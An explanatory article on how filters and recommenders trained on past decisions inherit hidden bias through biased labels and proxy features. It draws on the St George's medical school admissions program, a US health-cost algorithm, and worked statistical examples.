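# Hidden bias in recommendation and filtering systems learned from historical data

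## What a filter learned from past decisions is, and an early case

A filter is any system that scores or sorts cases to pass some on and hold others back. E-mail providers filter incoming messages, banks filter loan applications, and online shops filter a very large stock to pick the few products shown on a customer's first page. An organisation can write a filter's rules by hand or have a computer derive them from precedent data, which are records of past decisions, outcomes or behaviour.

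The second method is attractive because nobody has to spell out what makes a message spam or an applicant promising. This also means that the filter can use criteria nobody knows about. A learned filter can come to depend on a hidden criterion, which is a property that changes the filter's output although its designers or users did not choose it or do not know of it. Some hidden criteria are protected attributes, characteristics such as sex, ethnicity, age or disability on which the law restricts decisions. Many others are properties that no statute mentions, such as a customer's web browser or the form of a house number.

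### Labels, features, scores and cut-offs

Training starts from a table of past cases. Most columns hold features, the recorded properties that the system may use as input. One column holds the label, the recorded answer that the system learns to predict. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025), in *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law*, give the example of a spam filter built from a million messages, 60% of which people have marked as spam. The label is whether a message was marked as spam, and the features include its length, words, spelling errors and sender.

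Write x for the features of a case, y for its label and f for a rule that turns features into an output. Training searches a large family of possible rules for the one with the smallest average error over the n past cases:

minimise over f:  (1/n) · Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

L is the loss, a penalty that grows as the output moves away from the label. If the label is 1 for "accepted" and 0 for "rejected", a common choice is the squared difference between the output and the label. The formula has no term for merit, relevance or fairness. Its y is the label somebody recorded, so any systematic gap between the labels and the quality they are supposed to record (label bias) becomes part of what the filter is trained to match.

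A made-up example shows how a filter can learn an unwanted criterion. A college has records of 100 past applicants with identical grades, half from town A and half from town B. Its selectors accepted 30 of the 50 from A and 20 of the 50 from B, for reasons that no one recorded. The best rule that ignores the town scores every applicant 0.5 and has an average squared error of 0.25. A rule that scores applicants from A at 0.6 and applicants from B at 0.4 lowers that error to 0.24. Because training minimizes error using any information that helps, it produces the rule that uses the town, even though the gain is tiny and nobody asked for it.

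The college needs a cut-off to turn scores into decisions. With a cut-off of 0.5, all of these applicants from A pass and all of those from B fail, even though the records leaned towards A by only 60 to 40.

Keir, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Using artificial intelligence in medical school admissions screening*, describe a filter of this kind that they built for the Zucker School of Medicine in New York. They took 22,258 applications from five years and gave the system 20 features, including test scores, grades, hours of volunteering and the date the applicant submitted the form. The label was whether the school had invited the applicant to an interview. They trained the system on 60% of the cases, tuned it on 20% and tested it on the remaining 20%, where it matched the school's decision 88% of the time. Their other published figures imply that only about one applicant in six had received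 an invitation, so a rule that rejected everyone would have matched the school about 83% of the time. For a trial on a single year's 6,092 applicants, they set one cut-off for rejection and another for interview, and sent the 1,689 applicants who fell in between to human readers.

That system is a classifier, which assigns each case to a class by comparing a score with a cut-off. One applicant's result need not depend on anyone else's. A recommender ranks many items for a particular user and shows the top of the list, so whether an item appears depends on the competing items and on the user. The two usually learn from different data as well. Classifiers mostly use verdicts or outcomes (spam or not, loan repaid or not), while recommenders mostly use behaviour such as clicks and purchases. The two types overlap, however. A school with a fixed number of interview slots is in effect ranking its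 applicants, and many recommenders use a classifier to estimate the chance of a click for every item, then sort the items by that estimate.

### The program at St George's

The standard early example of a filter that adopted the criteria of past decisions also comes from a medical school. In the 1980s, St George's Hospital Medical School in London had about 12 applicants for each of its 150 places. It interviewed about a quarter of the applicants and offered places to roughly 70% of those it interviewed, so most rejections happened at the first screening of the paper forms. These figures come from *A Blot on the Profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), a British Medical Journal editorial on the official inquiry into the case.

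In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, the school's vice-dean and one of its assessors, began writing a program to take over this sift. He wanted to save labour and to apply one standard to every form, since different assessors could treat the same form differently. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, the school had both the program and the human assessors evaluate the 1979 applications. Lowry and Macpherson put the correlation with the panel's gradings at 90 to 95%. IEEE Spectrum describes the same figure as the share of cases in which program and panel agreed, which is a different measure. The administrators concluded that the program could replace the selectors, and by 1982 it was doing all of the initial selection.

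The application form from the universities' central admissions council had no question about race. The school deduced it from surname and place of birth and classed applicants as "Caucasian" or "non-Caucasian". Applicants could lose 15 points for having a non-European name, and women lost three points on average, regardless of academic record. As many as 60 of some 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview solely because of their sex or racial origin.

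Sixty in 2,000 is 3%, which is smaller than the 5 to 10% of cases in which the program and the panel disagreed in the 1979 comparison. The administrators could therefore have learned very little about the treatment of these applicants from a high agreement rate, even if the panel had treated them fairly. In fact, the panel marked such applicants down, so a program that did the same scored better on the test.

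Two senior lecturers, Joe Collier and Aggrey Burke, made the matter public. They had recently published an article accusing several other London medical schools of racist and sexist selection. Collier recalls in *a racist episode a necessary reminder* (2020), a first-hand account written 34 years later, that he saw a handwritten number on applicants' forms and wrote to the dean four times to ask how the school selected its students. He received one reply, which did not address the question, and was told in the corridor that he would not understand the computer program.

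In November 1986 Collier happened to pass an open door behind which a junior administrator, William Evans, was entering applications. He asked Evans to set the applicant on the screen to male and Caucasian, and the score was 19. He then asked for female and non-Caucasian, and the score changed to 37. Lower scores were better in this program. A 19 meant an interview and a 37 a rejection. Franglen came in by chance, and when Collier told him that the program was illegal, he answered, "It used to be worse." The 18-point difference equals the sum of the two penalties that the inquiry later reported, 15 and 3. Collier had improvised a paired test, which changes one property of an otherwise identical case and compares the outputs. But he changed two properties at once, so he could not tell from the scores alone how much each had contributed.

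The next day Collier and Burke wrote to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that then investigated racial discrimination in Britain. Collier reports that a senior committee had reviewed the program before the school adopted it and had seen nothing wrong, and that Evans had already raised the problem in 1984, but his line manager told him to keep it confidential. IEEE Spectrum also describes an internal review in which staff noticed the rules about name and birthplace. Franglen assured them that the rules came from data on earlier admissions and would make only a marginal difference. He was right about where the rules came from, but that data was the source of the bias.

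The Commission published its report on 25 February 1988. Four days later, a minister told Parliament that the school accepted the allegations as proven and had revised its procedures (Hansard, 1988). The Commission did not use its power to serve the school with a formal notice. The school offered places to three applicants it had rejected. The Commission recommended, among other things, that everyone who takes part in a selection should find out what the program they rely on contains. It also recommended that the national form ask about racial origin, because without that information no school could check its own record.

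St George's looked good by the visible measure, its share of students with non-European names, which was about 12% compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. *Racist AI behaviour is not a new problem* (Buckley, 2016) quotes a newspaper of the time, in which a spokesperson for the Commission saw no reason to think St George's selectors were "any more discriminatory than selectors elsewhere". The other schools had no program that anyone could inspect.

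### What the common retelling gets wrong

Later writers have often retold this as a case of machine learning. Buckley writes that the school trained the program to adjust its own weights using previous years' admissions. A commentary in the law-review journal Jotwell describes a hospital that "trained an algorithm", and the Eticas Foundation describes a program that learned from a sample of past screenings. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, calls the old admission files the program's training data.

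According to the Commission's own report, however, Franglen wrote the program's rules himself. The passage quoted in a later article by Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius describes how he spent several years watching the selectors decide and altered the program until it matched them. To make its output resemble the panel's, he knowingly gave negative weights to "female" and "non-Caucasian". No procedure found those weights for him, and anyone with access to the program could have looked them up.

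Franglen did slowly and by hand what the formula above does automatically, varying a rule until its output was as close as possible to a set of recorded verdicts. Even with the correction, the case is still good evidence that a system built to imitate past decisions will reproduce their criteria, including objectionable ones. It is no evidence that such criteria can arise without anyone's knowledge, although most people cite it for that claim, which needs support from other cases.

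### Three senses of "hidden"

The word "hidden" covers several different situations, and St George's fits only one of them well.

A criterion is unchosen if no designer decided to use it. Barocas and Selbst, in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, call the resulting discrimination "almost always an unintentional emergent property" of an algorithm's use. In the made-up example above, the town is an unchosen criterion that entered because it reduced the error. Franglen chose the penalties at St George's, but the surviving accounts do not settle whether the selectors he was copying had ever consciously chosen them.

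A criterion may be unreadable, meaning that nobody can find it by inspecting the system. Keir and colleagues used an ensemble of decision trees, a method that adds up the results of many small branching rules. They write that they could have printed every tree, but the result would have been much too complicated to understand, so they used a simpler approximation to estimate how much each feature contributed to the output. One of the highest-ranked features was "VIP", their label for a strong connection to the institution, such as a relative on the staff. They knew the model could use this feature because they had supplied it, but they needed the analysis to find out how heavily the model relied on it, whereas at St George's reading the weights would have been enough.

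A criterion may also be merely unexamined, meaning that the people who rely on the system could read it but have not. This happened at St George's. Lowry and Macpherson report that many of the staff had no idea what the program contained and that those who did know failed to report the bias. IEEE Spectrum attributes this partly to a belief that the machine was beyond question.

A filter's criterion can be readable even if nobody chose it. The computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin used a system called GRADE, which *Proactive and reactive engagement of artificial intelligence methods for education* describes as a logistic regression on past admission records. A logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability. Nobody chooses the weights, but anyone can print them. A criterion can also be chosen but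 unreadable, if a vendor deliberately puts it into a system that its customers cannot open.

What would help depends on whether a criterion is unexamined, unreadable or unchosen. An unexamined criterion needs someone with the authority and inclination to examine it. Inspecting an unreadable one achieves little, so the investigator has to test the system from outside, as Collier did with his two scores. Finding an unchosen criterion doesn't show where it came from. It may have come from the labels or from a proxy, a feature that carries information about an attribute the system was never given.

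Keir and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same facts. They suggest that their model may be most valuable for what it reveals about the admissions process, because a school can compare the priorities it professes with the ones its decisions imply. The St George's case supports this to some extent, since prejudice is hard to prove when it is spread across the judgement of a dozen assessors, but the program expressed it as a number.

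### Bias, as a tendency and as a wrong

Bias is a systematic tendency: outputs lean in one direction as some property of the case changes. "Systematic" separates it from scatter. Suppose that an assessor's grade for an applicant is

g = q + βa + ε

where q is what the school means to assess, a is 1 for an applicant with a non-European name and 0 for anyone else, β is the penalty that goes with such a name, and ε is mood, fatigue and luck. Average over enough forms and ε shrinks towards zero. β stays where it was.

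This is why aiming for consistency went wrong at St George's. A program fitted to many assessors' decisions removes the variation between them but keeps the average penalty. This may even make things worse for the applicants who are penalised. Where some assessors are less prejudiced than others, such an applicant has some chance of being assessed by a fair one, whereas the program applies the average penalty every time. Keir and colleagues, whose model also aimed for consistency, acknowledge that less variability may help against individual bias but does not eliminate systemic bias and "might in fact have the opposite effect".

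Bias in this sense is not necessarily bad. *Large Language Models are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (2024) uses a dictionary definition of bias, a predisposition for or against something, and points out that any useful function is biased by that definition. A spam filter is biased against messages that promise a magic weight-loss pill, as its users want it to be. Keir and colleagues deliberately biased their model by giving it features for under-represented minorities, to serve the school's aim of a diverse intake.

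In *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, Waters and Honenberger (2024) review attempts to say what makes such a lean a fault. Danks and London define bias as deviation from a standard. Waters and Honenberger object that this definition is too broad, because it would count every crime as a bias, as well as an athlete's failure at a try-out. They prefer the philosopher Kelly's account, in which bias in the critical sense is a systematic departure from "a genuine norm or standard of correctness", typically a norm that two things be treated the same. A coin that lands heads 60% of the time is also biased, but only in the sense that it departs from an expected symmetry, which wrongs nobody.

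On this view, a claim that a filter is biased is incomplete until one names the standard it violates. Waters and Honenberger distinguish several standards, including accuracy, which a system violates when its outputs systematically misrepresent the facts, and equal treatment, which it violates when it treats members of different groups differently. A system can meet one and fail the other. Lowry and Macpherson wrote that the St George's program added no bias of its own and only reproduced what the school's selection already contained. This is fair if the standard is the panel's past decisions, which the program copied closely. Under the Race Relations Act, however, the program discriminated unlawfully, and it did so by copying those decisions.

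The law does not supply a standard for every case. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius report that Dutch insurers charged some customers more for car insurance because their house numbers included a letter, as in 4A or 20C. No discrimination statute protects people with such addresses. They argue that such a distinction can still be unfair, for instance if it reinforces social inequality. Whether this one was a wrong or only a tendency depends on whether people at those addresses make more claims and whether they generally have less money, and the price list contains neither fact.

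## How past verdicts and substitute measures become the target

Before training a filter, someone has to decide which column of the records counts as the right answer. This is easy for spam because, as Zuiderveen Borgesius notes, people roughly agree on which messages are spam, but it is harder for an employer who wants to find good employees. Barocas and Selbst call the outcome that a system has to predict the "target variable", and much of their argument concerns how an organisation chooses one. Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, told the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission that "good" has no self-evident meaning and that an employer must replace it with something measurable.

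An employer building a hiring filter has to choose a measure of a good employee, which might be sales, length of stay or a supervisor's rating. Reasonable people will disagree about the choice, and each option can favour different groups. In an example from Zuiderveen Borgesius, poorer employees rarely live in the city centre and have a longer journey to work. If the employer judges employees by punctuality, the filter will tend to favour people who live nearby.

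Labels come in two kinds. A decision label is a verdict that somebody reached about the case, such as "admitted" or "hired", and it is biased if the deciders were prejudiced or shared a mistake. An outcome label is a later measurement that stands in for what the organisation wants to know, as medical spending may stand in for illness, or arrest for crime. Because it measures something else, it can be biased even if everyone recorded it correctly. Some labels are a bit of both. A supervisor's rating, for example, is supposed to measure performance, but it is also one person's opinion.

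### What a perfect learner of verdicts returns

Suppose that a filter has unlimited records of past decisions and that training works perfectly. Take all the past applicants who share the same features x, and let p be the proportion whom the selectors approved. If the filter gives each of them the score s, its average squared error on this group is

p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s²

which is smallest when s = p. The best possible filter is therefore

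f*(x) = P(past approval | x)

A filter trained on past decisions estimates the probability that the old selectors would have approved someone with given features. That probability reflects both their sound standards and their prejudices, to the extent that these left a trace in the features. More data and a better algorithm bring the estimate closer to this probability, which may differ from merit. Barocas and Selbst give the example of an employer who has consistently rejected graduates of women's colleges or historically black colleges. A computer trained on that employer's decisions can learn to reject them too, because training treats those decisions as correct.

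In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) measured how much of a known bias in training scores passes into a model's predictions. They took 1,112 real applications to a master's programme in public policy, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. They treated these scores as the truth, then deliberately biased them by raising men's scores and lowering women's by b points on average. They left sex out of the features and trained a regression mainly on the text of the applications, converted into lists of numbers.

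They then ran a paired test, producing a male and a female version of each application by changing names, pronouns, titles and similar cues. For a filter that predicts the spoiled score as well as its features allow, they prove that the average difference between the two versions is

bias = bias₀ + 2b · Δ

Here bias₀ is the difference that would appear if the filter had learned from the true scores. Δ is how much the edit from female to male raises the probability, estimated from the features, that the applicant is a man. If the features contained no information about sex, Δ would be 0 and none of the planted advantage would show up in the difference. In these applications Δ was 0.91, so nearly all of it did.

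Isley and colleagues next simulated admitting the top 20% by predicted score. As b rose, the share of women in the admitted class fell, reaching practically zero at b = 2.5. The average true score of the class also fell, because less qualified men displaced better qualified women. A 5-point gap between men and women is enormous on a scale where most applicants get between 10 and 17. Because the researchers added the gap themselves, the experiment measures how fully a filter inherits a prejudice, not how prejudiced real selectors are.

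The bias₀ term also mattered. A filter trained on the scores without any planted advantage favoured women slightly, by about 0.6 points, although this estimate is rather uncertain. Yet the officers' own scores showed no significant difference between men and women after the researchers adjusted for the qualities the officers look for. The text features probably missed something relevant that correlates with sex. So a lean in a filter's output does not by itself prove that its labels were biased.

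### How consistency sharpens a bias

The earlier formula for an assessor's grade, with its penalty and its noise, can show how much difference consistency makes. Suppose that a panel deducts 3 points from women, so that an applicant's score is

s = q − 3w + ε

where q is the grade the applicant deserves, w is 1 for women and 0 for men, and ε is random noise with a bell-shaped distribution and a standard deviation of 5. The panel passes everyone whose score is above a fixed cut-off.

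If a woman deserves a grade 2 points above the cut-off, the deduction puts her 1 point below it. She then passes only if the noise adds more than 1 point, which happens about 42% of the time. A man who deserves the same grade passes unless the noise subtracts more than 2 points, so he passes about 66% of the time.

A rule fitted to many of the panel's scores, using features that include or reveal sex, averages out the noise but keeps the deduction, as happened at St George's. The fitted score is q − 3w, and with the same cut-off the rule passes none of these women and all of these men.

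| Deserved grade, relative to the cut-off | Panel passes, women | Panel passes, men | Rule passes, women | Rule passes, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 below | 21% | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 above | 42% | 66% | 0% | 100% |
| 4 above | 58% | 79% | 100% | 100% |

The rule treats some women better than the panel did. Women who deserve a grade 4 points above the cut-off are now certain to pass, which closes the gap between them and equally good men. The rule harms only women who deserve a grade less than 3 points above the cut-off.

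Whether the total gap grows depends on how many applicants are in that band. If deserved grades for both sexes are centred on the cut-off with a standard deviation of 5 points, the panel passes 50% of men and 34% of women, while the rule passes 50% and 27%. The overall gap widens from 16 percentage points to 23, though the deduction is still 3 points.

### Why a model of a judge can still beat the judge

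This may seem to contradict an older finding in psychology, that a statistical model of an expert often predicts better than the expert does. Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, tested this with 29 clinical psychologists who had used personality-test results to rate how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. He fitted a weighted sum of the 11 test scores to each psychologist's ratings, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. When he compared the ratings and the models with the diagnoses, the model was more accurate for 86% of the psychologists. The typical gain was small, with the average correlation rising from 0.28 to 0.31.

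Goldberg's algebra explains where the gain comes from. Let G be the correlation between the judge's way of weighting the evidence and the best way, Rₑ the accuracy of the best weighting, and Rₛ the closeness with which the judge follows his or her own weighting. Apart from a small term for insights that a weighted sum cannot express,

accuracy of the judge ≈ G · Rₑ · Rₛ
accuracy of the model = G · Rₑ

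The model follows the judge's weighting perfectly, which amounts to setting Rₛ to 1 and leaving G unchanged. Another of Goldberg's results supports this account. Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists cancelled out most of the noise, and a model of that average was no better than the average itself (0.33 against 0.35).

Marking women down is a fault in G, so modelling the panel cannot remove it. Cronbach and Gleser pointed out in 1965, in a passage Goldberg quotes, that if judges share a misconception about some piece of information, a model of them will also weight it wrongly.

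Both findings hold in the worked example. If half the applicants are women and the grades are spread as before, the panel's scores correlate with the grades applicants deserve at 0.69, and the rule's scores at 0.96. The rule is much more accurate overall, but it also rejects every woman who deserves a grade 2 points above the cut-off. Someone who looked only at overall accuracy would see a large improvement and miss these rejections.

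In 1971, the psychologist Robyn Dawes stated that a model of a judge preserves the judge's valid principles as long as the judge's departures from them have no systematic relation to the features. Errors caused by headaches and boredom meet this condition, but a penalty based on sex does not. In *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972), Dawes reexamined why such models do well and wrote of his earlier explanation, "I was wrong." He had tried formulas with random weights, fixing only the direction in which each feature counted. On average they did about as well as the models of the judges, and sometimes much better. In one study, University of Illinois students predicted other students' grades with an average correlation of 0.33. Models of these judges reached 0.50, random weights 0.51 and equal weights 0.60.

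In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) found the same pattern in admissions. He compared an Oregon admissions committee's ratings of applicants with the faculty's ratings of the same people some years later, and the correlation was 0.19. A formula that gave equal weight to test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the applicant's college had a correlation of 0.48 with the faculty's ratings. The evidence is limited because only 23 students had usable committee ratings, and the faculty's ratings are verdicts too. A later meta-analysis, *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016), supports the general claim that models of judges outperform the judges. The models' advantage was larger in studies with an objective criterion than in those where the criterion was subjective or a test score.

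Dawes concluded that people are good at knowing which features matter and in which direction, but bad at combining them. If that is right, an organisation can use its selectors' knowledge without training a model on their verdicts, by asking them what they look for, scoring applicants on each item and adding up the scores. The total then won't directly include a penalty that no selector would put on the list.

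### Medical spending as a label for illness

The best-documented case of a biased outcome label comes from American health care. Health systems and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and doctors. Because the programmes are expensive, these organisations use software to choose the patients. Such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year, by industry estimates.

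In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the scores that a widely used system gave to 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The system's makers left out race and used features from the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

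The researchers compared Black and white patients who had the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

The cause was the label, the patient's total medical spending in the following year. The system predicted spending well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. The usual check, a comparison of predictions with recorded labels, would have shown almost no problem. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year, even though everyone in the sample had insurance. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including transport,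 the demands of work and child care, distrust of the health system and doctors' attitudes, but they could not separate their effects with the data they had. Spending depends on both how ill people are and how much care they get, so an accurate forecast of spending will underestimate the illness of people who get less care.

To isolate the effect of the label, the researchers trained three new predictors that differed only in what they were trained to predict. The table describes the patients each predictor placed above the 97th percentile. Avoidable costs are the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays.

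| Label | Black patients in the group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

All three labels are defensible for a programme meant to help very sick people and save money. They differ moderately in how much cost or illness they capture, but the proportion of Black patients nearly doubles from the first to the last.

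People often quote a larger figure from the study, that removing the bias would raise the proportion of Black patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. That figure comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. The simulation used illness recorded in the year after the score, which no filter could have known in advance, so the 26.7% figure is a better guide to what changing the label can achieve in practice.

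Doctors had the final say on enrolment but corrected little of this. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%.

### Changing the label or repairing it

Obermeyer and colleagues took their results to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The two teams then replaced the cost label with an index that combined health and cost, without changing the features or the training process. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. This is strong evidence that the label caused most of the bias.

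*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, a more recent study, offers a way to compare labels before training the final system. Its metric, AEq, is based on how readily a model learns from each group's data. Among patients whom the cost label marked as high-risk, AEq differed between Black and white patients by 0.47. With chronic conditions as the label, the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Among lower-risk patients, however, differences between the groups remained with every label.

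*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) proposes testing whether a finished model's output predicts the intended target significantly better than it predicts a sensitive attribute such as race. A model that fails this test has a problem in the choice of what to predict, so a good result on a standard fairness measure provides little reassurance.

These methods need a second measure to compare with the first, and someone with only a panel's verdicts doesn't have one. In the worked example, anyone who knew about the 3-point deduction could add 3 points to every woman's score and train on the result. But the records contain only the average difference between men's and women's scores, which is the sum of two unknowns, the panel's prejudice and any real difference in grades. A 3-point gap could come from a 3-point prejudice between equally good groups, or from a fair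 panel and a real 3-point difference, and collecting more of the same data would not distinguish them.

Researchers have developed methods that give some past cases more weight or adjust the loss for errors that are more common in one group. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) observes that these methods rest on simplifying assumptions, and Isley and colleagues add that the assumptions may not hold in practice. The methods need them because the records don't show how the bias got in.

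Isley and colleagues keep the biased labels but restrict the features, an approach close to the one Dawes's results support. With the admissions staff, they drew up 396 specific measures that the staff consider important, on subjects such as coursework, work experience and the content of recommendation letters. A language model scored every application on each measure, and the researchers trained a filter to predict the biased labels from these scores alone. In the paired test, the filter showed virtually no bias at any level of planted male advantage, and the classes it admitted had higher true scores than those chosen from the raw text.

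In the same experiment, filters that used the full text predicted the biased labels better than the restricted filter did, but predicted the true scores worse. Their extra accuracy on the labels came from learning the prejudice. An organisation that had only those labels, and picked the filter that best fit past decisions, would have chosen the wrong one.

The restriction only counters prejudice about attributes that are not on the list. When the researchers introduced an advantage for applicants who had studied economics, business or engineering, the quality of the admitted class declined as the advantage grew, because the applicant's subject was on the list, so the filter could reward it directly.

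### Whether an unbiased label exists

A better label may not exist. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* calls measurement bias inevitable. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) separates two situations that call for different responses. In the first, people could measure the target but have not done so for practical reasons, as with detailed assessments of health needs. In the second, nobody can observe the target, as with true criminal behaviour.

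Health belongs mostly to the first group, though its improved label is still imperfect. A chronic condition enters the record only after a doctor diagnoses it. If Black patients see doctors less often, their records will omit more of their illnesses, and the true gap at equal scores may be larger than 4.8 to 3.8. The new label is better than the old one but probably has a weaker form of the same fault, which money spent on better measurement could reduce.

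Isley and colleagues note that there is no consensus on what a school should reward in admissions, such as how much leadership experience should count. Better measurement cannot settle this, because the disagreement is about the aim. But a school can choose its target openly and work out beforehand whom each option would favour, as Barocas and Selbst urge employers to do.

The objection is strongest in criminal justice. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) reports that COMPAS, a score American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending, was trained on arrest data. The article contrasts two definitions of reoffending used in the debate about the score. One counts any new misdemeanour or felony offence within two years. The other, used by the news organisation ProPublica, requires an arrest with fingerprints, a charge and a court filing. The choice of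 definition changes who counts as a reoffender, but neither captures offences the police never learn of. Where police watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others, two people who behave identically can end up with different labels, and no equivalent of a blood test exists to reveal the difference. A filter trained on such records can at best estimate the chance of a recorded offence, so a judge who reads its score as the chance of a crime is relying on an assumption about policing that the records cannot confirm.

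## How an attribute that was left out returns through other features

A prejudice in the labels can harm a group only if the filter can distinguish its members from other people. The obvious precaution is to delete the column for sex or race before training, which computer scientists call fairness through unawareness. Isley and colleagues left sex out of their admissions data, but the text of the applications still revealed it almost completely.

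Barocas and Selbst, quoted by Zuiderveen Borgesius, trace this failure to "redundant encodings", meaning that data an organisation collected for other reasons also reveal who belongs to which group. A bank's loan records may never mention skin colour, for example, but the borrowers' postcodes will provide much of that information.

Sometimes a single feature is enough to infer the omitted attribute, as a first name usually is for sex. In other cases, each feature is only weakly related to the attribute, but many together are enough to infer it. Suppose that 60% of group A and 40% of group B have some trait, such as a subscription to a certain magazine. Guessing a person's group from that trait will be right 60% of the time. With 25 such traits, unrelated to one another within each group, choosing the group that most of the traits suggest is right about 85% of the time, and with 101 traits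 about 98%. A reviewer who checked the traits one by one would find each nearly uninformative.

### The weight that a stand-in inherits

Suppose that past decisions followed the rule

y = α + βS + ε

where S is 1 for members of group A and 0 for members of group B, β is the advantage that the deciders gave to A, and ε is everything else that moved them. Someone now deletes S and fits a straight line to the decisions using another feature, Z. The line with the smallest average squared error has the slope cov(Z, y) / var(Z), where the covariance (cov) measures how two quantities vary together and the variance (var) how much one varies by itself. If Z has no connection with ε, putting the rule for y into this expression gives

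weight on Z = cov(Z, α + βS + ε) / var(Z) = β · cov(Z, S) / var(Z)

When the attribute S is left out, the model gives weight to a correlated feature Z, even though Z played no part in the past decisions. The weight grows with the advantage that S carried in those decisions and with how closely Z follows S. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. It is an error for a researcher estimating the effect of Z, but training will not correct it in a filter that only has to predict the decisions, because relying on Z is the best use of the remaining information.

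Most features also have some influence of their own. If the deciders gave Z a weight of γ, then after the deletion of S its weight is

γ + β · cov(Z, S) / var(Z)

Such a feature is partly a reason and partly a stand-in, and the total doesn't show how much is which. A filter with many features, free to combine them in any way, does the same thing more thoroughly. Its best possible output is

f*(x) = h(x) + β · P(S = 1 | x)

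where h(x) is the deciders' own use of the features. Each applicant gets the old advantage in proportion to the probability, judged from the remaining features, that he or she belongs to group A.

### A club that becomes a criterion

Take two groups, A and B, equally large and equally qualified. A past panel accepted 60% of A and 30% of B. A certain club has 80% of A and 20% of B among its members, and the panel paid no attention to it. A filter that sees the club but not the group predicts these chances of acceptance:

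members: 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 30% = 54%
others: 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 30% = 36%

The formula gives the same 18-point difference, since β is 0.30, cov(Z, S) is 0.15 and var(Z) is 0.25. The organisation sets its cut-off at 45%, the panel's overall acceptance rate, so every member of the club passes and nobody else does.

| Who decides | Accepted from A | Accepted from B |
|---|---|---|
| Past panel | 60% | 30% |
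| Filter that sees the group | 100% | 0% |
| Filter that sees only the club | 80% | 20% |

Removing group membership from the data shrank the gap between the groups' average scores from 30 points to about 11, and fewer members of B lost their chance than if the filter had used group membership. But the cut-off turned that smaller gap in scores into a 60-point gap in acceptance rates, twice the panel's.

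The filter also rejects different people than the panel did. The fifth of A outside the club had a 60% chance of a place with the panel and now have none, although the panel's prejudice favoured their group. The fifth of B inside the club, who had a 30% chance, are now certain to get a place. Anyone who prints the filter's weights will see a bonus for club membership and no mention of the groups, and could easily think of a reason for the bonus, perhaps that members are sociable.

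### Planted prejudice with strong and weak proxies

The derivation implies that biased labels should do more harm where the other features reveal more about the group. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon and colleagues tested this on seven well-known datasets, five of tabular data and two of medical images. They left the protected attribute out of the features and changed some of the disadvantaged group's positive labels in the training data to negative. In Adult, a dataset from the 1994 US census used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, this meant that some well-paid women counted as low earners. In separate runs, the researchers removed part or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data. They left the test data unchanged and repeated each run ten times.

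The main measure of harm was the gap in true positive rates, which is the advantaged group's rate minus the disadvantaged group's. A group's true positive rate is the share of its positive cases that the filter recognises. The measure of proxy strength was how well a second model, trained on the other features, could predict the protected attribute. This model's score is the probability that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

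| Data and attribute | Proxy strength | Gap, original labels | Gap, 20% of labels flipped | Gap, all flipped | Gap, group removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, sex | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.06 |
| Adult, marital status | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| Crime, ethnicity | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Adult, sex | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| Skin images, skin type | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
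| German credit, age | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| COMPAS, ethnicity | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Folktables, ethnicity | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

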